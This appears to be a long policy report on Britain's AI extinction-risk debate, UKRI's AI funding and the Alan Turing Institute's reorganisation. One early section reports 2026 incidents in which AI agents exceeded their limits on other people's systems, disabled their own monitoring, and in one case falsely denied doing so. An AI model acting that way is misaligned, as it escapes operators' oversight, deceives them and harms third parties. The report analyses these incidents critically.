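Gowers had to restart his post for a related reason. He writes that he had been too lazy to read closely about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and had missed some of its more disturbing aspects. He also read Soares and Yudkowsky's book within 24 hours and thought it better than the reviews had led him to expect. Neither the incident nor the book led him to put a number on the risk. He remained far too uncertain to tell anyone which position was right, and hoped only that people who dismissed the risk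 for bottom-layer reasons would notice that there were answers to those reasons.

### What the agents did in 2026

In 2023 few people could have answered Sharkey with a real case, but by October 2026 AI companies were publishing such cases. OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026).

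In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable".

Two further cases are more troubling evidence. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems OpenAI used to watch them. One agent then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be a "benign" excess of persistence, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

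Anthropic described similar behaviour in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to American government agencies, usually because it worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case a Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a police website in Philadelphia. The site marked it as spam, and Anthropic took two months to detect and report it.

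These cases refute the claim that there is no evidence of AI systems escaping human control, if control means that a system stays within the limits its operators set. The agents crossed those limits on other people's computers. The delays in discovery matter as much as the acts, because an operator who finds out two months later was not in control during those months, whatever the agent was doing.

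They are much weaker evidence for the scenario in which machines turn on humanity. None of them involved an agent that pursued a lasting aim of its own, gathered resources for it and resisted correction for long. A simpler explanation for most of them is that developers train agents to finish tasks, and the agents learn to treat barriers as obstacles to get past. This roughly answers Gowers's old question about wants, because it explains unwelcome behaviour without any hostility. It does not settle whether a more capable agent trained in the same way would stop at minor damage.

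Nobody can turn nineteen incidents into a rate without knowing how many tasks OpenAI's agents carried out. The true number may be higher, because the count includes only cases the companies found and chose to publish. The figures may also overstate the problem, because many of Anthropic's cases came from evaluations, in which researchers may give a model unusual tasks.

Security specialists were less alarmed. After the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September over fears of runaway AI, the journalist Peter Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* reported their view that the incidents already on record called for tighter oversight, not panic. This advice makes sense whether or not AI threatens extinction, since the sort of oversight that would have caught the Philadelphia tip sooner would also catch something worse. But it assumes that people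 can tighten oversight as fast as the agents improve, which the worried academics doubt.

### Who gains from the warnings

Coxon's resignation revived the argument about company interests. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, accused both firms of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that this estimate was "not unreasonable".

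The fullest British attack on these warnings came from Philip Ball, a science writer. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) argued that people in the industry have mostly been wrong in their predictions and that working there makes them less reliable commentators. A month later, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, he went further and called extinction a story that the industry had imposed on everyone else. He argued that Silicon Valley had spent years promoting a myth of super-smart men who make things ordinary people cannot understand, and that a technology that might kill everyone flatters its inventors. Ball thinks the companies have promoted the myth so successfully that they now believe it themselves.

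That last concession makes the argument more plausible but harder to test. If the insiders are sincere, a resignation no longer counts against the theory, because Coxon could be both honest and deluded. Ball says the real counter-argument concerns the framing, not the numbers. But Ball's points about framing don't settle whether the danger is real, since a self-serving story can be true. Ball does show that an Anthropic employee's belief in the danger is not enough reason to share it.

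The mathematicians tried to meet this objection in advance. In the *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* they state that none of them has any significant involvement with AI companies. Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians and a fellow, supported them but was not eligible to sign because he had worked with the industry. Ben Green, a mathematician at Oxford, addressed the suspicion of company hype in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (2026), published on Tao's blog. He wrote that he and his colleagues could see "independently, and very clearly" that they should be very worried about the speed of development.

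The mathematicians could see the speed for themselves, which is a real answer to Ball, but on extinction they were still partly relying on the insiders. Luckhurst (2026) reports in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* that the letter followed warnings by AI executives of a 10% chance of extinction in the next decade, a figure that no theorem proved by a model could confirm.

In *AI's existential crisis*, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) argue that because AI companies are warning of existential risks from their own products, the public that funds and fuels AI should demand more than promises of economic growth. Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter study the regulation of technology at the Oxford Internet Institute. Their demand holds up whether or not the warnings are true, since growth would be poor compensation for an existential risk, and false warnings would mean that the companies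 had been frightening people about their own products.

Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, took a similar position at Chatham House, a London think tank on international affairs. He thought people should take Anthropic's warning seriously, but should not let it be used as an excuse to entrench the American laboratories or escalate rivalry with Beijing. This seems the most useful form of the argument about interests, because readers can consider how each proposed remedy would affect the firms without first deciding whether the warning is true. For example, a licence that only three companies could afford would suit those companies, whereas a pause in development would not.

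### What a figure such as 50% means

Geoffrey Irving wants a pause. He worked on AI safety at OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of AISI. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. By then he had left AISI and was chief scientist of an organisation called Resolution, so he was writing for himself and not for the government.

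Irving uses 50% as a rough figure to reflect that several of the most basic debates about AI remain unresolved, and he thinks people cannot expect to resolve them until it is too late to change course. He expects decisions over the next two to ten years to determine the outcome. The odds depend on what AI will be capable of, what will motivate it, and what people do. He thinks a short list of abilities would be enough for AI to kill everyone. This is an implicit reply to Lawrence, since a machine could have all of those abilities without being a "general vehicle".

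Sceptics say that such figures have no evidence behind them, and in one sense they are right. Anyone can check a weather forecaster's 50% chance of rain by counting how many days with that forecast were wet. Irving's 50% is a degree of belief, like a juror's confidence in a verdict, and nobody can check it this way because there are no past human extinctions to count.

An estimate made by multiplying the probabilities of several steps is also sensitive to small differences of opinion about each step. Suppose extinction requires a machine to become able to kill everyone, to be disposed to do something that would have that result, and to meet no effective human resistance. If each step is 80% likely, given the ones before, the probability of extinction is 51%. At 50% for each step it is 12.5%, and at 20% it is below 1%. Reasonable people could defend any of these estimates on present knowledge,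 and their disagreement about the total comes from disagreement about the steps.

The published figures measure different things. Hubinger's is for the next decade, while Irving sets no date for the deaths. Krueger, who left AISI in early 2024, considers extinction "more likely than not" unless governments change course, according to Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* Many philosophers prefer to discuss existential catastrophe, which covers any permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, including futures in which people survive. An estimate for that should be higher than one for extinction, but journalists often treat the two as equivalent.

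All this is a reason to distrust the numbers, including confident low ones. Sharkey's certainty that there is no threat is also a belief with no track record behind it. The Lords committee thought extinction within ten years highly unlikely, but it had no more data on extinctions than Irving. The sceptics can say that the burden of proof lies with whoever makes the alarming claim. That rule is sound for claims about ghosts, but doubtful for a technology whose makers are trying to build something cleverer than people and cannot say how it will behave.

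Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, offers a way to think about AI catastrophe without estimating its probability. Bales notes that people who model risks look for failures plausible enough to deserve study or precautions, not only inevitable ones, and proposes to treat AI catastrophe the same way. Similarly, an engineer can reinforce a bridge against a flood without first showing that one is coming. This method can justify research, monitoring and safety tests. It would struggle to justify Irving's pause, because justifying a measure with such large drawbacks requires some idea of how likely the harm is and whether the pause would reduce it.

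More evidence would help both sides. *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) argued that better tools for measuring the safety of advanced AI were urgently needed. The 2026 incidents suggest that such tools might track, for example, how often agents exceed their instructions, how long they go undetected, and whether either figure falls as the models improve. These measurements would not give the probability of extinction, but Irving and his critics could at least agree in advance on which way a result should shift their views.

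### Whose opinion this was

There seems to be no survey of British AI researchers' views on extinction risk. The closest is an international one, in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers from leading AI conferences in late 2023. On most versions of the question, the median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. That is far from Sharkey's flat denial and further from Irving's roughly even odds. The survey also predates the advances that alarmed the mathematicians.

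Without a British survey, the views of a few prominent people cannot be taken to represent the profession. Many of the best-known voices are not senior academics in the field, since Ball is a writer, Irving came from industry and government, and Green and Gowers are mathematicians. Newspapers also tend to pick people with firm opinions, which leaves out those who, like Gowers, are still making up their minds. Oxford alone could supply most of the positions in the debate, because Wooldridge, Green, Bales, Osborne, Barez, Mittelstadt and Wachter all worked there.

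The letter to Nurse is the nearest thing to a headcount, but it is a poor one because nobody knows how many mathematicians read it and decided not to sign. By November about 500 more mathematicians had endorsed it. On 29 October around 300 scholars attended a Royal Society conference on mathematics in the age of AI, with another 700 online. Green and his Oxford colleague Jon Keating convened it to look for a "constructive path". Luckhurst doubted that the signatories had a conference in mind when they asked for an emergency.

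## What the research councils chose to fund

Several of the professors who argued about extinction risk had also won public research grants or sat on the panels that awarded them. Research councils publish their funding decisions but rarely their views on how dangerous AI is. Their main AI programmes between 2019 and 2026 included little research on frontier-AI safety.

### From a theme to an award

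The Treasury sets each department's budget in a spending review. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology then works out with UKRI how much UKRI should spend and how much should go by other routes. Ottoline Leyser, then UKRI's chief executive, explained this to MPs in evidence published by UK Parliament, and accepted that UKRI handled about 45% of public investment in research and development. According to further evidence published by UK Parliament, UKRI aims to encourage researchers' own ideas while linking them to national priorities such as the industrial strategy.

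A council turns a priority into a theme and then into a call, which is an invitation to apply that sets the subject, the maximum grant and who is eligible. Academics send in proposals, other academics review them, and a panel ranks them. The council funds the highest-ranked proposals until the money runs out. Researchers can also send EPSRC their own ideas without waiting for a call.

The UK government presented the Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships as a way to carry out the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a plan for economic growth that the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote for ministers. Applicants could work in any subject UKRI covers, but had to be established researchers "without a background in core AI research", according to the University of Bath's *Demand management in place for Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships*. Each university could enter four people.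 The second stage, UKRI's *Turing AI pioneer interdisciplinary fellowships (invite only)*, was open only to those whose outlines had succeeded. UKRI (2025) offered to pay 80% of a project costing up to £2,187,500, or up to £1.75 million, over at most three years.

Frontier-AI safety could have been excluded at any of these stages without anyone deciding against it. The plan behind the call was about growth, and the eligibility rule kept out the computer scientists who know frontier models best. A university with four places to fill had reason to prefer its most established researchers, and few panel members have worked on frontier models.

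The rules would have allowed a virologist to propose measuring how much a chatbot helps someone trying to make a pathogen. A list of winners cannot show whether nobody proposed this, a panel rejected it, or the wording of the call put people off.

The 80% rule leaves a fifth of a project's cost unfunded. Alex Chalmers points out, in the essay reposted by Muffett, that universities can cover the gap from foreign students' fees and a block grant of about £2 billion a year. He thinks this favours universities over everyone else who might do research. Much frontier-AI safety work takes place in companies and small charities, which have no student fees.

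### Responsible AI UK

On 14 June 2023, a week after Rishi Sunak announced the Bletchley Park summit, UKRI awarded £31 million to Responsible AI UK, a consortium led by the University of Southampton. It was the largest item in a package of more than £50 million, according to Times Higher Education's *Southampton to lead £31 million ethical AI research project* (2023). The UK government's *£54 million boost to develop secure and trustworthy AI research* also lists £2 million for 42 feasibility studies in the package.

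The consortium's money came from the Technology Missions Fund, which UKRI created to speed up the development, adoption and spread of technologies the government considers critical. Chalmers says the new science department pressed UKRI to free up money so that ministers could show they were investing in their latest priorities. According to Chalmers, UKRI gathered £250 million from old budgets, struggled to find projects worth funding and turned to the universities for help. The fund later grew to £320 million.

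The account of pressure from ministers relies on Chalmers's mostly unnamed interviewees, but the programme's own dates fit the claim that the money came before the projects. According to RAi UK's first annual report, *Vision to Reality* (2024), the programme started on 1 May 2023 and held its first public meeting on 26 June. The consortium then held more than 20 roundtables across the four nations of the UK to decide what to study. UKRI had set it up partly to award grants to other researchers, so it had to find out what they could offer.

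The roundtables produced three themes. One covered organisations and economies that use AI, and another covered law and regulation. The third, "Addressing Harms, Maximising Benefits of AI", could have included harms from frontier models. The call for the largest grants, known as Keystone Projects, opened on 30 November 2023, four weeks after the Bletchley summit, so applicants knew what ministers were worried about. It offered £2 million to £3.5 million each for up to four projects, according to MCTD, a Cambridge research centre on technology and democracy.

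Responsible AI UK gave £10.5 million to three Keystone Projects, according to the University of Southampton's *£12million for UK projects to address challenge of rapid AI advances* (2024). UKRI's *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances* lists the projects' fields as health and social care, law enforcement and financial services. All three were about AI that people were already building and using.

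Researchers on PROBabLE Futures, the responsible AI project on law enforcement, follow the output of AI tools from the police through the courts to probation. For instance, a face-recognition system might report a likely match, but the word "likely" may have been dropped by the time the match reaches a jury. Marion Oswald, who leads the project, thinks a miscarriage of justice is "only a matter of time". The team has collected studies of mock trials to see how uncertain AI evidence affects verdicts, and is writing a checklist for police forces.

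In its second annual report, RAi UK (2025) sorts 28 projects by the sector they should affect. None of the titles refers to weapons, attacks by advanced models or loss of control. Even the two case studies under "Defence and Security" are about policing and criminal justice. Titles are weak evidence of what a project studies. One project, AdSoLve, does study large language models, but it looks at their limitations in medicine and social settings.

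One of Chalmers's two criticisms of the programme is that some of the research was trivial, such as work on music to keep tired drivers awake and on personal carbon budgets. Neither project is named in the list of 28, though an earlier hub on autonomous systems, which has a single entry, may have funded them.

The other complaint is that the programme spent its time on talk when the Technology Missions Fund was meant to get technology into use. Chalmers counted six achievements in the first annual report and noted that two amounted to holding roundtables and giving presentations. The count is correct, and the other four were 23 new research projects, a scheme for AI "champions" in hospitals, 15 early-career researchers and six projects on skills.

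Most of these are things the programme had started, which is reasonable for a first year. The second report should contain more results, and it lists 157 publications, 432 "engagement activities" and 36 influences on policy. These figures come from Researchfish, a database in which grant holders record their own results. They measure how active the researchers were, and are little evidence of whether anyone now uses AI more responsibly.

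The case studies provide better evidence. Researchers at Sheffield Hallam University consulted the public and police specialists and used the results to develop 12 principles and an assessment tool for police forces. Sarah Kiden, a Southampton researcher, gave oral evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in October 2025. The programme had worked with 416 outside organisations, 236 of which were companies.

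Chalmers's complaint about purpose is really about UKRI, since Responsible AI UK did more or less what UKRI had paid it to do. The June 2023 announcement said the consortium would create a "research and innovation ecosystem". The consortium's leaders included two people who gave evidence together to the Lords. Wendy Hall, who said there that ministers were too preoccupied with safety, chairs its council of ambassadors, and Muffy Calder led its work on skills.

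The programme's clearest link to frontier-AI safety was the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and about 100 experts helped write. Gopal Ramchurn, the programme's chief executive, was a senior adviser on it, but his main subject was sustainability.

### Twenty fellows

The Turing AI Fellowships began in 2019 as a £46 million scheme to keep leading AI researchers in Britain and attract more from abroad. The Alan Turing Institute ran the first round and EPSRC has run the later ones, according to the UK government's *Turing Artificial Intelligence Fellowships*. On 16 November 2026 UKRI announced 20 new fellows at a cost of more than £39 million. Seventeen are Pioneers and three are Global Fellows, who are AI researchers moving to Britain from abroad. UKRI offered up to £4.5 million for each Global Fellow.

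Nearly all the fellows use AI, and many could claim some benefit to safety, so this section sorts them by the purpose stated in UKRI's short description of each project. Frontier-AI safety and responsible AI have their usual meanings. Core methods covers projects that aim to produce a better AI technique, and applications covers projects that use AI to answer a question in another field.

A description that fits two categories is classified by the goal it states, not the method. The table applies this rule to the first six fellows on UKRI's list.

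| Fellow | University | Stated topic | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiago Sogo Bezerra | King's College London | Better neutrino measurements, with possible uses in monitoring nuclear reactors | Applications |
| Roisin Buckley | Glasgow | Conditions underground and on the seabed | Applications |
| Neil Cummins | London School of Economics | More than a million handwritten wills | Applications |
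| Jocelyn Monroe | Oxford | Trustworthy AI for spotting extremely rare events, developed through the search for dark matter | Core methods (doubtful) |
| Jonathan Phillips | Exeter | Understanding and designing proteins | Applications |
| Michael Inouye | Cambridge | Large-scale health data | Applications |

Monroe's project is the hardest to classify. It uses dark matter research to develop a better AI system, so it is not an application. The word "trustworthy" could put it under responsible AI, but spotting rare events is a technical problem, and the description does not mention the people a system might affect. UKRI does not claim that the project bears on frontier-AI safety, though one could argue, at a stretch, that a method for finding one unusual signal among millions might one day help to catch a model that misbehaves very rarely.

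The two other doubtful cases are not AI safety research. UKRI advertised the cohort as improving "nuclear safety", but this describes Bezerra's work, which would make reactors safer. Phillips's subject, protein design, worries frontier-AI safety researchers because a tool for designing useful proteins might also design harmful ones. But his project uses AI for medicine, biotechnology and environmental sensing, and does not study that danger.

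Five of the six are therefore applications of AI, and none is about frontier-AI safety. Buckley's project, which is typical, should reduce the cost and delay of building offshore wind farms and other large projects, according to Glasgow City of Science & Innovation's *University Of Glasgow Researcher Awarded Prestigious UKRI AI Fellowship* (2026).

Six fellows are less than a third of the cohort, but the rules of the two schemes suggest what the others are likely to be doing. Pioneer fellows come from outside core AI research and are supposed to apply AI to a problem in their own field. The three Global Fellows are the most likely to work on the safety of advanced models. If only those three did, frontier-AI safety would have 15% of the places. UKRI's summary of the 20 fellowships mentions new therapies, diagnosis, nuclear safety and clean energy, but no danger from AI.

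The Pioneers must account for at least £25 million of the total, or nearly two thirds, because three Global Fellows could cost at most £13.5 million.

The Pioneer rule cannot be the only reason for this pattern, because UKRI also described the work of AI specialists by its uses. The 2024 round was for leading AI researchers, and UKRI's *World-leading researchers named as Turing AI fellows* describes three people sharing £15 million for work with uses in personalised care, climate prediction and cancer diagnosis.

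The fellowships can still be a good use of money. Studying a million wills could teach historians a lot about how people lived, and offshore wind farms need good surveys of the seabed. UKRI set out to spread AI through British research and, judging by the list of fellowships, seems to have succeeded.

### Where frontier-AI safety got in

Doctoral training was an early way for AI safety research to get public funding. In October 2019, Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced 16 Centres for Doctoral Training in AI, according to the UK government. Each centre takes in a group of students every year and trains them together. The government decided to fund centres in AI, and universities competed for them and proposed the subjects. King's College London and Imperial College London won one in "safe and trusted AI", and the University of York opened another, in safe AI systems, in 2024.

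The London and York centres both used "safe" in an older sense. The London centre concentrated on symbolic AI, in which researchers can check a system against an explicit description of what it should do. York's grew out of engineering machines such as driverless vehicles, whose makers have to show that the machines will stay safe throughout their working lives. This is real safety research, but it is hard to apply to a language model because nobody can write down everything such a model should do. The centres have probably helped most by training doctoral researchers in safety who can move to newer systems.

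The clearest case is the Systemic AI Safety Grants, which AISI launched in October 2024 with EPSRC and Innovate UK, UKRI's agency for business. Systemic safety is about how well society and its services cope as AI spreads through them, for example whether a hospital could keep running if a model it relied on failed. It overlaps with both kinds of safety.

Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reported a first round of £4 million, enough for about 20 projects at up to £200,000 each, and a planned total of £8.5 million. The government committed the money through the AI Safety Institute (AISI). The institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024) answers common questions from companies and universities and gives an AISI address for any others. AISI seems to have set the agenda, while the councils contributed their experience of running grants.

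AISI led a second scheme, the Alignment Project, which launched in July 2025 with £15 million. It funds research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people want. UKRI was one of several partners, along with Anthropic, Amazon's cloud computing business and Canada's AI safety institute. AISI wrote the research agenda.

This pattern fits the view that the councils would support frontier-AI safety when another body asked them to, but did not seek it out. It also fits the kinder explanation that they recognised AISI as the expert and let it lead.

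### UKRI's strategy and the sums

In February 2026, UKRI promised in its *AI Research and Innovation Strategic Framework* to direct more than £1.6 billion at AI in six priority areas: developing the technology, using it in research, training people, getting businesses and public services to adopt it, making it responsible and trustworthy, and building data and computing facilities.

Charlotte Deane, who heads EPSRC, wrote in the foreword that UKRI would have to "take account of issues such as alignment, environmental impact, malicious use, and appropriate regulation". Later in the document, UKRI promises greener AI several times, and a stronger evidence base for policy and regulation. Alignment and malicious use do not come up again, although UKRI plans to work with the national security agencies on AI for cyber defence.

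Safety appears mainly under responsible AI. UKRI says it will support technical research on "assurance, safety, explainability, bias mitigation", but it doesn't give a budget for any of the four. Its targets for 2031 include systems proven to be safe, fair and accountable in regulated sectors such as medicine. David Leslie's 2019 guide for civil servants had the same aim.

Another target is for Britain to lead the world in several kinds of AI, including "agentic AI", which UKRI lists next to systems that keep a human in the loop. UKRI published the framework a few months before OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents began breaking into other people's websites, but the Institute had already warned the Lords about autonomous agents in 2023. UKRI could have set aside money to study these agents when it decided to promote them.

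The framework ends with the expectation that AI will become as ordinary as statistics or computers. Many academics share that view, and if it is right, the rest of the document is reasonable, because ordinary tools don't need a programme to keep them under human control. But the view largely excludes the possibility that AI could escape human control, which 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society thought urgent seven months later.

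According to UKRI, Deane defended the strategy as a set of bold choices in areas where Britain could lead. Testing frontier models was arguably already such an area, thanks to AISI, but it is not one of the strategy's six.

Frontier-AI safety was a small part of what the councils funded. The full £8.5 million planned for the systemic grants is just over a quarter of the first award to Responsible AI UK and about half of one per cent of the £1.6 billion. UKRI would pay up to £4.5 million for a single Global Fellow, more than the whole first round of systemic grants. The systemic grants and the Alignment Project's initial £15 million, both led by AISI, together come to less than Responsible AI UK's £31 million, and most of the money for those two schemes did not come from the councils. These budgets cover different periods, so the comparison is only rough.

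UKRI repeatedly found more money for other things, so a shortage of money does not explain the gap. Responsible AI UK grew from £31 million to £35 million. UKRI had planned up to 12 Pioneer Fellowships and awarded 17. In June 2026 it decided to open two new AI research laboratories instead of one and raised the budget from £40 million to up to £60 million. It also put £19 million into projects that help businesses adopt trustworthy AI, according to UKRI's *£19 million to accelerate trustworthy and responsible AI*.

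The best defence of the councils is that the government had already given the job of testing to AISI, and that a university department without AISI's access would have done the same tests worse. On this view, the councils were right to fund subjects that AISI did not cover.

The argument works for testing but less well for the rest of the field. AISI recruits from universities, so it depends on others to train its future staff. Research on why models misbehave, or on how to measure their honesty, can often use models that anyone can download. And if nearly all the money for frontier-AI safety comes from AISI and the companies, few specialists will be in a position to criticise either. A research council is well placed to fund specialists who are independent of both. If UKRI had deliberately left frontier-AI safety to AISI, it could have said so in the framework, which does not mention AISI.

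## The Institute's crisis and its redirection by government, 2023 to 2026

EPSRC's AI programmes had funded little work on frontier-AI safety, but EPSRC also paid the Alan Turing Institute's core grant, which gave it some power over the Institute's work. It used that power to ask for fewer projects and clearer accounts. Ministers then asked the Institute to work mainly on defence. Between 2023 and 2026 the Institute lost its chief executive and its chair, and ended or handed over about three quarters of its research projects, including much of its work on online safety and the social effects of AI.

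### The 2023 review

EPSRC reviews the Institute every five years. For the 2023 review it chose a panel of seven outsiders, chaired by Nick Jennings, the vice-chancellor of Loughborough University. Two members came from the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory and none from an AI company. The panel first met on 10 May 2023 and finished in December, and EPSRC published the findings in April 2024.

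UKRI's *Review to shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* stressed the value of the Institute's work, while Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024) led with the faults. Both were fair accounts of the review panel's findings. The panel praised the research and the staff but had serious doubts about how the Institute made decisions, spent money and dealt with other organisations. Some academics complained that the Institute competed with them for grants, or that a single university could have done the same research, but others told the panel the opposite.

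It mainly criticised the trustees' vetoes, which it thought no board member of a national institute should have. It also could not work out from the documents how the Institute had used EPSRC's core funding, and it received no financial plan for the next five years.

UKRI's auditors, who worked alongside the panel, had the same difficulty. They rated the Institute's handling of grants "limited assurance" because staff did not fill in timesheets consistently and the Institute could not show that they had worked the hours it charged to UKRI projects. UKRI decided to check the Institute's final claims more closely until the Institute fixed this. The auditors did not allege that anyone had misused money, and EPSRC was partly responsible for the confusion. The Institute charged its overheads at a flat rate that EPSRC had accepted as a stopgap, and it kept its core accounts on a cash basis because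 EPSRC had once told it to.

The panel set four conditions for further core funding. The Institute had to adopt a constitution that ended the founders' control, explain what its *Turing 2.0* strategy would produce, write an implementation plan that named the existing activities that would stop, and produce a five-year financial plan. If the Institute met these conditions, the panel wanted EPSRC to give it at least its existing £15 million a year and to commit the money for several years at a time.

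Nothing in the review, including its conditions, concerned language models. This was partly because EPSRC had agreed the panel's terms of reference that May, before Rishi Sunak announced the Bletchley Park summit. But the panel was still interviewing people that autumn, including Yarin Gal of the Frontier AI Taskforce. The panel's chair, Jennings, had just helped to write the AI Council's paper urging ministers to act on foundation models. The panel acknowledged that AI had changed during the review, but the AI Safety Institute appears only in a list of bodies whose relationship with the Alan Turing Institute needed sorting out.

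The panel judged the Institute against the Institute's own strategy, which it found promising. An organisation can satisfy a review like that and still miss the same things as before. The panel did not ask whether the Institute had noticed the most important development in its field, and if not, why not, although its chair was well suited to ask.

The panel was much more positive about the Institute's work on ethics. It called the guidance for civil servants a "significant achievement" and recommended that the Institute do more to spread responsible AI, in Britain and abroad, with partners such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and Responsible AI UK. It also wanted the Institute to apply its ethical findings routinely to its own research, and was unsure how the ethics teams would fit into a strategy built around health, the environment and defence. It warned in passing that defence partnerships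 might be in tension with responsible innovation.

### A larger grant and an unhappy staff

The founders and trustees agreed a new constitution on 8 February 2024. The five universities each kept the right to a trustee, but they could now only propose candidates, and the board chose. There had to be at least as many independent trustees as trustees from the founders, and the independent chair had a casting vote. The two groups became equal in number only in June 2025, according to the Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025).

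EPSRC then awarded the Institute £100 million in May 2024, a third more than the panel's minimum. Payments started at £18 million for 2024–25 and were to rise by £1 million a year to £22 million in 2028–29. The award came with a review at the halfway point, so the later midterm review was planned from the start and was not a punishment.

Conflict inside the Institute continued despite the funding. Early in 2024, more than 180 people signed a letter objecting that it had given four senior scientific posts to men. The review panel had also found that the research teams were diverse but their leaders less so. In December, 93 members of staff, about a fifth of the workforce, told the trustees that they had no confidence in the executive team, which was then deciding which projects to end.

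The staff were objecting to how their leaders ran the reorganisation, not campaigning for one kind of AI safety over another. But the two subjects soon became hard to separate, because several of the projects listed for closure were studies of AI's effects on people.

### What the Institute closed

In the spring of 2025 the press reported that the Institute was closing or moving elsewhere almost a quarter of its 101 projects. By September the number was 78. According to its annual report, the Institute had reviewed more than 100 projects and decided to "close, spin out or complete" 78 of them.

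These figures may not measure the same thing. A project that reached its planned end would be in the 78 but probably not in the earlier figure, and the Institute may have closed more projects over the summer. Either way, only about a quarter of the portfolio continued. The published total does not separate projects that managers cut short from those that finished, so critics who describe all 78 as axed go beyond the evidence.

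The annual report names none of the 78. The Guardian's reports that summer described some of them. Among the projects it listed for closure were:

- work on AI systems that detect online harm, the field in which the Institute's researchers had produced HateCheck;
- research on social bias in the results AI systems produce, and on how AI might affect human rights and democracy;
- tools to help policymakers deal with inequality and high prices in the housing market;
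- a study of how big policy decisions, such as the Covid lockdowns, affected inequalities in health.

The Institute kept some of its health research, including a partnership with the drug company Roche and a project on computer replicas of individual patients' hearts. Its researchers have built more than 3,800 of these replicas to study how age, sex and obesity change the heart's electrical behaviour. The Institute seems to have preferred health projects that build a tool a hospital could use, and it dropped a project on whether government decisions had treated people fairly.

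Innes wrote that the closures did not reflect on the quality of the work, and that the Institute had to concentrate on a few problems to achieve anything on a national scale. This was a reasonable argument, since the Institute had only about four employees per project across 101 projects, including support staff. The closures also followed from the review, which had called for the Institute to say what it would stop doing.

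The same review had asked for more work on responsible AI, and the Institute seems to have ended up with less. Ethics and policy became a function called Digital Society and Policy, which was to respond to requests from government and others instead of running its own programme. The trustees commissioned an outside review of this function during the year. Their reserve for the safe and ethical AI programme fell from £0.8 million to £0.6 million. The reserve was not an annual budget, and outside grants may have paid for other work, so the fall shows only that the trustees were not building up the programme.

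Moving to work on request makes studies like HateCheck less likely. David Leslie's guide began with a request from government, but HateCheck did not. It tested commercial products whose makers had not asked for it, and it is hard to see which government department would have ordered the study.

Online safety researchers could not count on AISI to take over their subject either. When ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, they said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The Turing and AISI were giving up much the same subjects within months of each other. Universities and Responsible AI UK still covered them, but without the Turing's standing in Whitehall.

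Because of the closures, the Institute also lost people who could have been useful to frontier-AI safety, since many of the skills used to build HateCheck are also needed to evaluate a chatbot. These skills were scarce in Britain in 2025, and some of the researchers had already left.

### Kyle's letter

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, wrote to the Institute's chair, Doug Gurr, in July 2025. He wanted defence and national security to be at the core of its work, with closer links to the armed forces and the intelligence agencies, and suggested that its executives should have relevant backgrounds. He also warned that the government could review the Institute's long-term funding the following year, although the £100 million settlement made 14 months earlier was supposed to give it five years of certainty.

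The new direction was less of a change than the letter's tone implied. Defence and national security had been one of the three grand challenges in *Turing 2.0* since 2023. Before Kyle wrote, the Institute was promising "autonomous defence of our critical national infrastructure", a phrase the technology news site Fudzilla quoted in a report on the project cuts. Jon Crowcroft, the Cambridge computer scientist, told the Guardian that staff were more bewildered than rebellious, since the Institute had already turned towards security as its funders wished.

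Kyle's letter ended the equal partnership of health and the environment with defence. In sending it, a minister had also, in effect, told an independent charity that its managers were the wrong people to run it.

Charity trustees must judge for themselves what serves their charity's purposes, and the Institute's legal purpose is education and research in data science. But its trustees could hardly ignore the letter, because about 70% of the Institute's £49 million income in the year to March 2025 depended on government. EPSRC, a research council funded by the government, provided £20.3 million, and the subsidiary that handles defence and security work, which depends on government customers, brought in another £14.4 million.

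This fits poorly with the earlier reforms. In 2023 the panel had insisted that a national institute should be independent of "corporate or other vested interests", and the universities gave up their control to make that possible. In June 2025 the independent trustees came to equal the universities' trustees in number, and the letter arrived the next month. The government had freed the Institute from the universities' control and then began to act like an owner itself. As the funder, it is entitled to choose what it pays for, but it could have done so openly by rewriting the terms of the grant.

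Some outsiders thought Kyle was being too gentle. The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, said that month that the Institute should be "dismantled and rebuilt from the ground up", according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ‘ground up’, says think tank* (2025). The think tank wanted a complete overhaul of leadership and governance so that the Institute could credibly help meet the country's needs in AI, data and national security. Two years earlier the Blair Institute had proposed replacing it with a laboratory for leading AI research, but by 2025 critics judged its usefulness mainly by its contribution to security.

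### The complaint and the resignation

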